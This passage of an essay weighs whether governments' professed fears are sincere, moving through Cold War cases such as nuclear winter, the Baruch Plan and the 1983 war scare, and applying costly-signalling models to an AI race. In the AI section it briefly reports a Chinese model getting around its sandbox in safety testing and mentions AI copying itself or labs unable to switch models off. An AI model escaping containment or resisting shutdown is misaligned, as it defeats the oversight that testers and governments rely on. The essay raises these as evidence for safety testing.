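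Soviet scientists also seem to have been unprepared for the idea. According to Goure, Soviet manuals published between 1973 and 1982 treated smoke from nuclear fires as a local problem, if they mentioned it at all. In a May 1983 talk in Moscow on how the atmosphere would respond to explosions and fires, Golitsyn said of the models needed, "Such models do not exist in the world today." He used Crutzen and Birks's estimates without naming them. If Soviet intelligence had invented the hypothesis, it could have given its scientists something to present.

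The American analysts of 1984 were looking for Soviet manipulation and had access to secret intelligence, yet they traced the ideas to the United States. Tretyakov, born in 1956, was in his mid-twenties when the *Ambio* article appeared, and was probably repeating what he later heard in the service. The KGB may well have helped to publicise nuclear winter, and officers who wanted credit for a successful campaign had reason to claim they had started it. This explanation of how the story arose is a guess, and *Comrade J* offers no document that would settle the matter.

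### Whether the warning was true

Moscow used the warning strategically, but only research on fires and climate can determine whether it was true, and that would be so even if Tretyakov had been right about the idea's origin. In the 1980s people on both sides often treated evidence about the warning's political use as evidence about its truth, or the reverse. Sagan treated Soviet agreement as scientific support, while Goldansky and Kapitsa, two Soviet scientists, wrote in *Izvestiya* in July 1984 that Americans who doubted the conclusions were serving "aggressive politicians".

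In a *New York Times* interview in February 1985, President Ronald Reagan mentioned the idea of nuclear winter, which he attributed to scientists. He recalled the nineteenth-century "year without a summer", which followed a volcanic eruption, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do if one volcano could do that. Reagan evidently found the idea plausible while he continued to modernise his nuclear forces, which is another reason not to treat the Soviet build-up as strong evidence that Soviet warnings were insincere.

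Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, said in an interview in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him and others to act. This is the closest there is to direct evidence that the hypothesis influenced a Soviet leader, but it is a retired politician's account of his own motives, given fifteen years after he took office. Analysts in 1984 could not have foreseen this influence, because Gorbachev was not yet in power.

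Later research has not settled the size of the effect. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people could die of hunger after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Their estimates depend on how much soot the fires would send high into the atmosphere. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a 2025 study by the US National Academies for Congress, found large gaps in the data and models, including those for the fires and their smoke. On this evidence the claim that a small nuclear war would end human life was an exaggeration, but the danger may still be enormous. The analysts of 1984 had acknowledged that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the cooling could still significantly damage crops in some areas.

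### Applying the same tests to AI

Governments that share a worry about AI may be relying on the same research. If a Chinese official warns that AI could copy itself and cites American experiments, the warning shows that he has read them and perhaps believes them, but it adds no evidence of the danger. Chinese laboratories can contribute more independent evidence than the Soviet Computing Center did, because they train and test their own models. For example, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around its sandbox at the British AI Security Institute, a result that did not depend on American data.

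Scientists could not burn a hundred cities to check their estimates of nuclear winter, but AI researchers can run a system in a controlled environment, repeat the test and let others try it. These tests still leave room for disagreement, since a mild result today is weak evidence about a much more capable system next year. But a government that refuses to share any results has a weaker excuse than Moscow did, because many of the tests reveal no military secrets.

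Continuing to build also casts more doubt on a professed fear of AI than on one of nuclear winter. A Soviet leader could consistently fear nuclear winter and keep his missiles, because the catastrophe would come only if somebody used them, and he thought that having them made this less likely. If a government fears losing control of AI, the danger comes partly from the systems it is building, so continuing to build them is harder to reconcile with that fear, even if it trusts a rival's engineers less than its own.

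The AI equivalent of a food stockpile might be a set of plans to keep hospitals and power stations running with their networks disconnected. A government that feared AI catastrophe would want such plans whether or not its rival slowed down. But a government that feared only ordinary hackers would want many of them too, especially after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Plans for dealing with a model that its laboratory could no longer switch off would be stronger evidence that a government feared AI catastrophe.

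## Cold War peace campaigns, disarmament offers and the 1983 war scare

American officials distrusted Soviet warnings of nuclear winter partly because the two governments had spent almost forty years accusing each other of professing fear to gain an advantage. The accusations began in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan and the Stockholm Appeal

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." He proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. It would be able to inspect any country, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to shield a state that broke the rules. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs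 only once the controls worked.

Soviet officials read the plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. Until the last stage, only the United States would have bombs, while other countries would already have opened their territory to inspectors and given up building their own. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and then, within three months, destroy all existing bombs, which at the time were all American. Each government would punish violations under its own laws.

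Moscow was right that the Baruch Plan favoured the United States. In July 1946 President Harry Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. That precaution would have suited a frightened government as well as one that only wanted to stay ahead. Soviet objections were also self-interested, because Stalin had ordered a crash bomb project in August 1945. His physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, days before the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Few historians think that any version of the plan would have stopped Stalin from building a bomb.

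In March 1950 a Soviet-backed peace committee meeting in Stockholm, led by the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, called for a ban on atomic weapons and declared that the first government to use them should be treated as a war criminal. The organisers claimed almost 500 million signatures, including those of the entire adult population of the Soviet Union. The United States relied on atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, so the appeal condemned American strategy but not Soviet strategy. In July Secretary of State Dean Acheson called it a propaganda trick. North Korea had invaded the South a few weeks earlier, and documents released in the 1990s show that Stalin had approved the attack while the signatures were being collected.

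Acheson was right about the sponsors. In November 1949 the Cominform, through which Moscow directed European communist parties, told those parties to make the peace campaign central to their work. But many people who signed in Western countries had no such instructions and were simply afraid of atomic war. Signing carried some risk in the United States, where the government prosecuted the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who had circulated the appeal, as an unregistered foreign agent. A court acquitted him. An American signature was therefore better evidence of fear than a Soviet one, which a citizen could hardly refuse to give.

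### The clause that the other side must refuse

In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), the political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that each superpower's disarmament plans combined attractive promises with at least one feature that the other side could not accept. Spanier and Nogee called this feature the "joker". When the other side refused, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether.

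On 18 September 1959, Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces, war ministries and military academies within four years. Foreign bases would close in the second of three stages, and nuclear weapons and missiles would be eliminated in the third. Inspectors would have free access everywhere only after disarmament was complete. American troops would therefore have left Europe while Soviet missiles were still in place, and Western governments would have spent years disarming without being able to search for weapons that Moscow had kept. Washington regarded the plan as propaganda, but in November the United States joined every other UN member in endorsing the goal of general and complete disarmament. The endorsement committed nobody to a particular order of steps.

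In the two-state model, a state's refusal of a treaty can reveal how frightened it is. Suppose one state offers a treaty under which both slow down, and both would keep to it. Accepting gives each state 50. If the offer fails, both race, and an unafraid state gets 32.5 while a frightened one gets −55. The treaty is therefore worth 17.5 to an unafraid state and 105 to a frightened one. Now suppose the proposer adds a clause that reduces its rival's payoff by 60, perhaps by requiring the rival to open its military laboratories to foreigners. A frightened rival would still accept and an unafraid one would not, so a refusal would show that the rival was not very frightened. If the clause reduced the payoff by 120, both types would refuse, so a refusal would not show which type the rival was.

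A proposer's willingness to wreck its own treaty is also evidence of how afraid it is. If the treaty fails, an unafraid proposer loses only 17.5, which a modest propaganda victory may outweigh, while a frightened one loses 105. A government that knowingly adds an unacceptable clause is therefore probably not very afraid. But a frightened government may also need a clause that its rival hates. It could not safely sign without inspection, because slowing while the rival secretly raced would give it −72, which is worse than racing. To tell a joker from a necessary safeguard, an observer can ask whether the proposer would accept a substitute that protected it as well and burdened the rival less.

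Khrushchev may have had a reason to delay inspection other than forcing a refusal, since the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles and early inspectors would have exposed his boasts about them. He also wanted a smaller army, and in January 1960 he announced a cut of 1.2 million men, about a third of the armed forces. He carried it out until the Berlin crisis of 1961 interrupted it. American officials were right to distrust the plan as a whole, but anyone who dismissed all of it missed his real interest in reducing troops.

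### Two pledges and the conduct behind them

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. Within about two years the government had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while secretly developing such weapons, and which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

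The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation about contaminated meat plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The deception lasted so long partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who also defected, later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating as well. If his colleagues believed the same, the Soviet government broke its word partly because it feared that the United States had already done so.

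The second pledge came in June 1982, when Gromyko, by then foreign minister, read the UN a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promising that the Soviet Union would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had more tanks in Europe than NATO, which openly planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. After German reunification, Western researchers found East German records of Pact exercises, some held after 1982, that included early nuclear strikes. The records do not show what a leader would have ordered, since exercises prepare officers for many contingencies. By the 1980s Soviet planners also seem to have hoped to win without nuclear weapons. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were much weaker.

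American intelligence found another reason to doubt the Soviet no-first-use pledge. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB was running a computer model meant to warn when Soviet strength had declined so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. The board, a panel of outside advisers, also thought that some Soviet forces had prepared in November 1983 either to strike first or to retaliate immediately. A government that feared attack enough to consider striking first might make such a pledge sincerely and then break it out of fear.

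### A fear that Washington took for propaganda

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders repeatedly said American policy was bringing nuclear war closer. They had an obvious reason to say so, because NATO was preparing to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe and Moscow hoped Western voters would prevent it. Tension rose further on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet interceptor shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons.

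The Soviet armed forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier versions of the exercise. The board found that Soviet forces had put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert, suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. American commanders learned of some of this at the time. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the chief of intelligence for US air forces in Europe, recommended keeping American forces at their existing readiness, and the Soviet alert ended with the exercise.

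In May 1984 American intelligence agencies completed a secret estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). Its analysts wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They called the talk of war propaganda meant to discredit American policy and strengthen peace movements abroad. They based much of their argument on seeing no general alert of Soviet forces and no tone of fear in Soviet diplomatic messages. They reasoned that a government expecting an attack would have alerted more than a few air units. They also noted that Moscow had sometimes avoided confrontation, for example by warning its ships to keep clear of American vessels in the eastern Mediterranean.

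The analysts judged that Soviet leaders were seriously worried about the long-term American military build-up and doubted only that those leaders expected war soon. They also admitted that they knew too little about the leaders' state of mind, how the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, made decisions, and how Soviet officers had interpreted NATO's exercises. Nobody had yet compared in detail what the two sides' forces did. The main conclusion was worded confidently despite these gaps.

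A month later William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent President Reagan a memorandum that supported the opposite view. His warning staff had listed Soviet preparations that included delayed troop rotations, wider call-ups of reservists and a factory that had switched from tractors to tanks. Casey distinguished political bluster from acts that "carry large costs", and wrote that the costs added "a dimension of genuineness" to Soviet expressions of concern. Reagan called the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, was less convinced. He knew that the United States did not intend to attack, so he found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear it. He also asked why they had not raised their fear through diplomatic channels.

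McFarlane's first reason was poor evidence because he knew American intentions from having helped to form them, whereas Soviet leaders could only infer them from speeches and deployments. When the British government warned Washington that something was wrong, some American officials likewise suspected that it wanted Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles. In August 1984 a second estimate repeated the conclusion of the first almost word for word.

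### The reassessment of 1990

The judgement might have stood if Perroots had not written to senior officials in January 1989, shortly before he retired, that the agencies had not taken the war scare seriously enough. The advisory board then read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the release of the board's report, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, took 12 years to obtain.

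The board relied partly on evidence that had been unavailable in 1984. In 1985 the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky, who had been secretly working for Britain, escaped from Moscow and described a KGB operation called RYaN, an acronym from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Since 1981 it had required officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise Western strike. A directive of February 1983 told the KGB's London office to report every two weeks even if it had nothing new. In July 1985 American analysts concluded that Moscow was very unlikely to have planted such orders for them to find. Soviet leaders had little reason to give secret orders that assumed the danger was real if they were only trying to frighten Western voters.

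The board also reconsidered the evidence that had seemed to show calm. American monitoring systems looked for signs that war would begin within a month or two and were less suited to detecting slow economic and military preparation. When intelligence officers had no information about a unit, they assumed its readiness was unchanged. The board added that a frightened government might prepare quietly to avoid provoking the attack it feared. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that a government was afraid hard to disprove, because both an alert and the absence of one can count as evidence for it.

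Some of the preparations were burdensome and visible. In March 1984 the Politburo decided for the first time since 1968 to keep army trucks and soldiers out of the harvest. The draft took men up to 35 regardless of family difficulties. These measures were harder on Soviet consumers and families than speeches were, but a government planning for a long rivalry might have taken them without expecting an attack.

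The secret reports reaching Moscow were weaker evidence than the secret orders. According to the board, none of the London officers who worked on RYaN's political reporting believed an attack was close, but they still sent whatever matched the requirements. One report relayed a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a cable of strategic importance. Another, which headquarters praised as especially interesting, described an appeal for blood donors. The leaders' fear led them to demand alarming reports, which then seemed to justify that fear.

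The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. It mainly criticized how the 1984 analysts had reached their verdict. It wanted estimates to set out the rival explanations, give each a probability, and weigh the harm of rejecting one that turned out to be true.

In the two-state model, the board's method gives a different answer from simply choosing the likelier explanation. A frightened receiver loses 46 if it wrongly dismisses a sincere sender and 17 if it wrongly believes an insincere one, so it should slow once the chance of sincerity passes about 27%. At 30%, a government that chose the likelier explanation would race when it should slow.

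### Historians who still doubt the scare

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was a cover for attack. Drawing on archives across the former Warsaw Pact, he finds that RYaN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in November 1983, and that Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. He lists Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny among other scholars who have questioned the story of a near miss. In his view, the West may hold ample documents showing that its officials believed in the danger, but those officials may still have been wrong.

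One of his best pieces of evidence is a remark by Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union. In July 1981 Andropov told Erich Mielke, head of East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. He thought Washington wanted military superiority so that it could force Moscow to give way without fighting.

The National Security Archive has published Soviet documents that suggest fear of an attack. According to the Archive's introduction, reprinted by History News Network, Andropov told KGB officers in the same year that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. He made both statements in private, so secrecy does not help determine which one better expressed his view. They are also compatible, since a leader who thinks an attack unlikely may still want early warning of one.

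A week after Able Archer, Soviet defence minister Dmitry Ustinov said publicly that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real deployments. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) reports that a General Staff journal took up his warning in February 1984. The journal was confidential and read by Soviet officers, not Western voters. The Archive also published an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former missile forces officer, recalled his unit going on combat alert, but it concedes that there is no evidence a Soviet launch was "imminent". British intelligence records add some support. Unredacted (2017), the Archive's blog, cites Ministry of Defence papers showing that at least some British officers saw "an unprecedented Soviet reaction" by March 1984.

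The two sides of this debate partly answer different questions. The evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack in November 1983 is weak, and the analysts of 1984 were probably right on that point. There is much stronger evidence that the KGB and parts of the armed forces feared a surprise attack in the coming years. The estimate's broad label of propaganda gave Reagan a poor idea of this longer-term fear. According to Jones and colleagues, he later asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just "huffing and puffing".

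### Gorbachev's test moratorium and troop cuts

When Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, officials in Washington already discounted almost anything Moscow said about nuclear danger. That July, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join.

The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet moratorium and kept testing. American officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests and could easily pause, while the United States still needed to test new weapons. Moscow could also resume whenever it liked. These were good objections to a pause of a few months, which an insincere government could have announced without giving up much. They became weaker as Gorbachev repeatedly extended the moratorium, while the United States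 carried out about twenty tests and the Soviet Union none. In 1986 he also let American scientists install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after more than 18 months, the administration had hardly changed its position.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years without asking for anything in return. It would withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove units trained for assault landings and river crossings. It would also give up 10,000 tanks across Europe. The New York Times compared the speech to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points. Governments changed their views more slowly. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said that the Cold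 War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance.

The troop cuts persuaded more people than the testing moratorium had, for reasons that had little to do with how strongly Gorbachev felt. NATO's greatest worry in Europe was a sudden armoured attack, and the cuts removed some of the forces that could have launched one. The West could watch the tanks leave, using satellites and its officers in East Germany. Rebuilding disbanded divisions would take much longer than resuming tests. Gorbachev had also asked the United States to give something up as part of the moratorium, which made it easy to see as an attempt to slow American weapons, but he asked for nothing in return for the troop cuts.

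The cuts were also announced later than the moratorium. By December 1988 the superpowers had agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors on each other's territory, and Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan. If Gorbachev had announced the cuts in 1985, Western officials might have been almost as suspicious of them as they were of the moratorium. Some of his generals opposed the cuts, but the Soviet economy could no longer easily support such large forces, and a government that only wanted to save money might have done the same. Whatever his motive, NATO faced fewer tanks, so it could welcome the cuts without first deciding whether he was sincere.

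### How often the rivals judged rightly

| Case | What the state professed | What others later learned | Did the rival judge rightly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Fear of atomic war | Truman would keep the bomb until controls worked, and Stalin was already building one | Moscow was right about the American advantage, but had little proof of a trick |
| Stockholm Appeal, 1950 | Fear of atomic war | Moscow backed the campaign while it built bombs | Washington was right about the sponsors and wrong about many signers |
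| Disarmament plan, 1959 | Willingness to abolish all armies | Khrushchev did want fewer troops, but had missile weakness to hide | Partly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Renunciation of germ weapons | Biopreparat developed them for almost two decades | Washington suspected cheating from 1980 but underestimated its scale |
| No-first-use pledge, 1982 | Refusal to use nuclear weapons first | Some Pact exercises included early nuclear strikes | NATO was probably right to rely on it little |
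| War scare, 1983–84 | Fear of an American attack | Secret orders reflected a similar fear, though evidence of expected immediate attack is weak | Washington was too dismissive |
| Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Wish to end nuclear testing | Gorbachev went on to larger concessions | Washington was too dismissive |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | Willingness to reduce the threat to Europe | The withdrawals went ahead | Western opinion mostly believed him, and was right |

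This table is not a reliable basis for estimating how often governments feign fear. Historians know about these cases because of events such as a defection, the collapse of a government or a long legal dispute over documents. Successful deceptions may still be secret. Sincere warnings that everybody believed caused no dispute and attracted few historians, so the famous cases overrepresent disputed warnings. The Soviet side is also unusually well documented because its allies' archives opened after 1989, while records in countries whose governments survived are often still closed.

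In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer from its published history of American foreign relations without announcing the change, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025). Some of the documents that the Archive then republished showed that Soviet military leaders had feared a Western first strike.

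## Costly signals and how they earn belief

Gorbachev's troop cuts persuaded many people in the West partly because giving up the tanks would have made little sense for a leader who planned to use them. Economists call such an act a costly signal. The sacrifice is worthwhile for only one type of sender, so a receiver who sees it can tell which type sent it.

### From job applicants to states

The idea came from the study of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can observe applicants' education but not their productivity. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but the less productive group finds it harder, so an amount *y* costs them *y* and costs the other group only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain standard of education and 1 to everyone else.

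If the standard is 1.2, a less able worker who reached it would be left with 0.8. Such a worker does better to skip college and take the wage of 1. An able worker who reaches the standard is left with 1.4, so able workers go to college. The employer finds that educated workers are more productive and keeps paying them more. Any standard between 1 and 2 has this effect. If education were equally hard for both groups, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a degree.

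Proof of this kind can be wasteful. If half the workers are able and the employer ignores education, it pays everyone the average, 1.5. Under the education standard of 1.2, able workers end up with 1.4 and the others with 1, so both groups are worse off.

In Spence's model, education is less of a burden for able workers than for less able ones. A given sacrifice, by contrast, may hurt a frightened government as much as an unworried one. But the frightened government gains more from being believed, so it will make a sacrifice that the unworried one refuses.

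### The price of proving fear

In the two-state model, an unafraid sender gains 51.5 from persuading a frightened receiver to slow down instead of racing, while a frightened sender gains 105.

Suppose the sender publicly gives up something valuable but unrelated to the race, and that the receiver would slow if it did.

| Price of the sacrifice | Net gain if unafraid | Net gain if frightened | Who would pay |
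|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.5 | 75 | Both |
| 60 | −8.5 | 45 | Only the frightened sender |
| 110 | −58.5 | −5 | Neither |

As with a backlash at home, a sacrifice between 51.5 and 105 separates the two types. Both types would make a smaller sacrifice, so it wouldn't persuade a sensible receiver, and neither would make a larger one. The bottom of the range is better for everyone. A frightened sender that sacrifices 52 ends up with −2, much less than the 50 it would have had if the receiver had taken its word. One that sacrifices 100 ends up with −50, hardly better than the race it was trying to avoid.

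These figures assume an even race. Suppose instead that the sender has one chance in four of winning, whether both states race or both slow. An unafraid sender now gains 75.25 from being believed, because it would probably have lost a two-sided race. A frightened sender gains 97.5, a little less than before, because a joint slowdown leaves it behind. The signal must therefore cost between 75.25 and 97.5 to be credible. If the sender's chance of winning is below about 7%, no cost makes the signal credible, because an unafraid sender would gain more from being believed than a frightened one. A state that is far behind therefore has the most trouble proving that its warnings are sincere.

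### Tied hands and other ways to pay

The sacrifice in the table is an example of sinking costs, in which the sender gives something up now and cannot recover it whatever happens later. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared this with tying hands, in which the sender arranges to suffer a penalty later if it breaks its word. In his formal model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

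Tying hands also involves a smaller loss in the AI race. Suppose the sender promises to slow and faces a penalty of 40 if it races instead. A frightened sender keeps the promise and incurs no penalty. An unafraid sender gets 50 if it keeps the promise and 44 if it breaks it (84 from racing alone, less the penalty), so it keeps the promise too. It is also willing to make the promise, since otherwise both states would race and it would get 32.5. The receiver still can't tell whether the sender is frightened, but it no longer needs to know, because either type would slow. With a penalty below 34, an unafraid sender would promise and then race.

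The promise is dangerous if the rival races anyway, because a frightened sender must then either slow alone, for a payoff of −72, or race and incur the penalty, for a payoff of −95. It could promise to slow only as long as its rival does, but then the two governments need a way to tell who raced first.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observes that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender's later conduct. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of signal, so Quek adds the two missing from Fearon's account.

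Installment costs are costs the sender must pay in the future whatever it does. When the United States puts nuclear weapons in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost, while guarding and maintaining the weapons costs money every year. These yearly payments persuade the receiver only if it believes they will continue. In the AI model, four yearly payments of 15 add up to 60, enough to separate afraid senders from unafraid ones. But an unafraid sender that expected to win the race after two years would expect to pay only 30.

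The sender incurs reducible costs in advance and can recover some or all of them by doing what it said it would do. Quek's examples include President John F. Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Moving them reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war, so the effort would be useful if Kennedy fought and wasted if he was bluffing. The Soviet leader Khrushchev also received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. A comparable signal about AI might be a large public testing centre, which would be much more useful to a country that held back its models for long tests than to one that rushed them out.

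Most real acts combine several of these costs. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens, but it also makes victory more likely if war comes. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) models both effects and finds that bluffing becomes possible, contrary to Fearon's result. A government that dismantled a data centre would likewise lose money and make itself less able to race. An expensive gesture may therefore still be insincere.

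### Signals and indices

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a sender can choose in order to create an impression, from indices, which an observer trusts because they are hard to fake. Spence borrowed the terms for the labour market, where an applicant's education is a signal and age is an index.

Jervis was puzzled that cheap signals seemed to matter so much. Quek quotes his observation that Kennedy's actions in the 1961 Berlin crisis were cheap and hardly improved America's military position. Quek answers that Kennedy's civil defence programme and fallout shelters also carried reducible costs, which made a threat to fight more believable than the expense alone would suggest.

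Once a government knows what evidence its rivals use to judge its fear, it can fake that evidence. If American analysts had announced in 1984 that they would judge Soviet fear of nuclear winter by the size of the country's grain stores, Moscow could have built large ones for show. The secret orders telling KGB officers to look for signs of a nuclear attack were closer to an index, meaning evidence that is hard to fake, because Moscow did not expect Western governments to read them. In an AI race, an index of fear would have to be just as hard to fake, such as a long record of abandoned training runs that a government had tried to hide.

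### Reassurance and coercive bargaining

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied the idea of costly signals to states that could cooperate but distrust each other. He concluded that a trustworthy state can reassure another if it is willing to take greater risks for cooperation than an untrustworthy state would.

The two-state model fits this description. Suppose the sender slows first, irreversibly, without knowing whether the receiver is frightened enough to follow. If the receiver follows, both get 50. If the receiver races ahead, a frightened sender gets −72 and an unafraid one gets −12. A frightened sender will take the risk if the chance of being followed is above 14%, because it gets −55 from a race. An unafraid sender will take it only if the chance is above 72%. If both sides think the chance is about 50%, a receiver that sees its rival slow first can conclude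 that the rival is frightened.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over how often states can send such signals. Some scholars think well-meaning states have to assume the worst about each other. Others think such states should always be able to find a gesture that is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives reasons to think reassurance is possible but difficult. In coercive bargaining, a state wants its rival to believe that their goals conflict sharply and that it will fight unless the rival concedes, whereas in reassurance it wants the rival to believe their goals are compatible.

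In Yoder's account, strength is easier to prove than peaceful intent, because a state that buys weapons to show resolve also gets the weapons. Reassurance usually leaves even an honest state worse off in some way. A state that cuts its army to calm one neighbour is less safe from the others, and an arms treaty is persuasive only if it favours the other side. A government that slowed its AI laboratories to reassure one competitor would also fall behind all the others, a loss the two-state model leaves out. Some frightened governments would refuse to slow down for that reason, so a refusal is weak evidence that a government is unafraid.

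Yoder also argues that rising powers find it particularly hard to reassure others. A state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to cooperate now, whatever it plans to do later, because a hostile act might provoke others to hold it back. American observers had this difficulty in judging China's intentions in the early 2000s. The calculation for a state with one chance in four of winning leads to a similar conclusion, because a state that is behind and unafraid gains more from deceiving its rival.

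A government's warning about AI can be reassurance or a demand. "We are afraid of losing control of these systems" is reassurance if it means that both governments want to avoid the same catastrophe. If the speaker adds that the rival's models are the danger and that the rival must change course, it is also making a demand, and it gains by exaggerating how much the two sides' interests conflict. The article in which China's minister of state security named American models as threats shortly before Xi's visit to Washington could be read either way.

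Yoder notes that a receiver often cannot tell which issue lies behind an act. China may want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources or for national identity, which matter little to the United States, or for regional military power or control over shipping, which matter a great deal. Similarly, American limits on chip sales could come from fear of catastrophe or from a wish for military superiority, so a Chinese official would learn little from them about whether Washington was afraid.

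Statements about priorities can earn belief in bargaining. Yoder cites a model by Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that says it cares more about one issue gives up some of its chances on the other, so its rival has reason to believe it. If a government dropped a demand for advanced chips in return for joint safety tests, it would show that it valued the tests more than the chips. But this would not prove that it feared an AI catastrophe, because it might value the tests for the access they gave to a rival's models.

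The receiver can also make deception less rewarding. Yoder suggests that a state facing a rising rival could impose limited restrictions whatever the rival says or does, since a rival that will meet some opposition anyway gains less by pretending to be friendly. By that logic, Chinese professions of fear might be slightly more believable if American chip controls stayed in place regardless than if Washington offered to lift them in return for reassuring words. Steady controls would also give a sincerely frightened China less to gain by speaking up.

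### Who punishes a broken promise

Tying hands works only if someone will punish the sender for not following through. In Fearon's theory, that is usually the public at home, when a leader makes a threat and fails to carry it out. Political scientists call this punishment audience costs.

Leaders may face less punishment for breaking promises of restraint than for failing to carry out threats. Yoder notes that voters often value a reputation for toughness and are more likely to punish concessions than displays of strength. A president who promised to slow AI development and then sped it up to beat China might even become more popular. In experiments Yoder cites, audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or did not appear at all. Allies could instead punish the country that broke its promise, but only if they wanted the slowdown and could manage without that country.

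Even for threats, there is little evidence from real crises that audience costs matter. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and, in a passage quoted by Quek, found "little evidence" that audience costs had been crucial in any of them. In 2011 Snyder and Borghard reported finding no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a public threat. They also found that people's concern for national honour depended little on whether the leader had made an explicit threat, and that authoritarian governments did not understand audience costs the way theorists did. If they are right, Beijing might not regard an American president's promise to slow AI as binding, even if he staked his reputation on it.

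Audience costs may not be limited to democracies, however. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that elites who can remove an autocrat can also punish him for backing down, and Quek cites several later studies that find audience costs relevant under authoritarian rule. The Soviet Central Committee had that power, and in 1955 it brought down Malenkov, but his offence was sounding afraid. An elite like that would discourage a leader from promising restraint, and might not mind if he broke the promise.

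Investors may be a more reliable audience than voters. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that a leader's words alone can reassure another state when companies under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. If AI companies cancelled data centres after a government promised to slow down, the promise would be expensive for a government that did not fear AI catastrophe. In an AI race, though, the companies might wait to see whether the rival government slowed down too.

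### How people read costly signals in experiments

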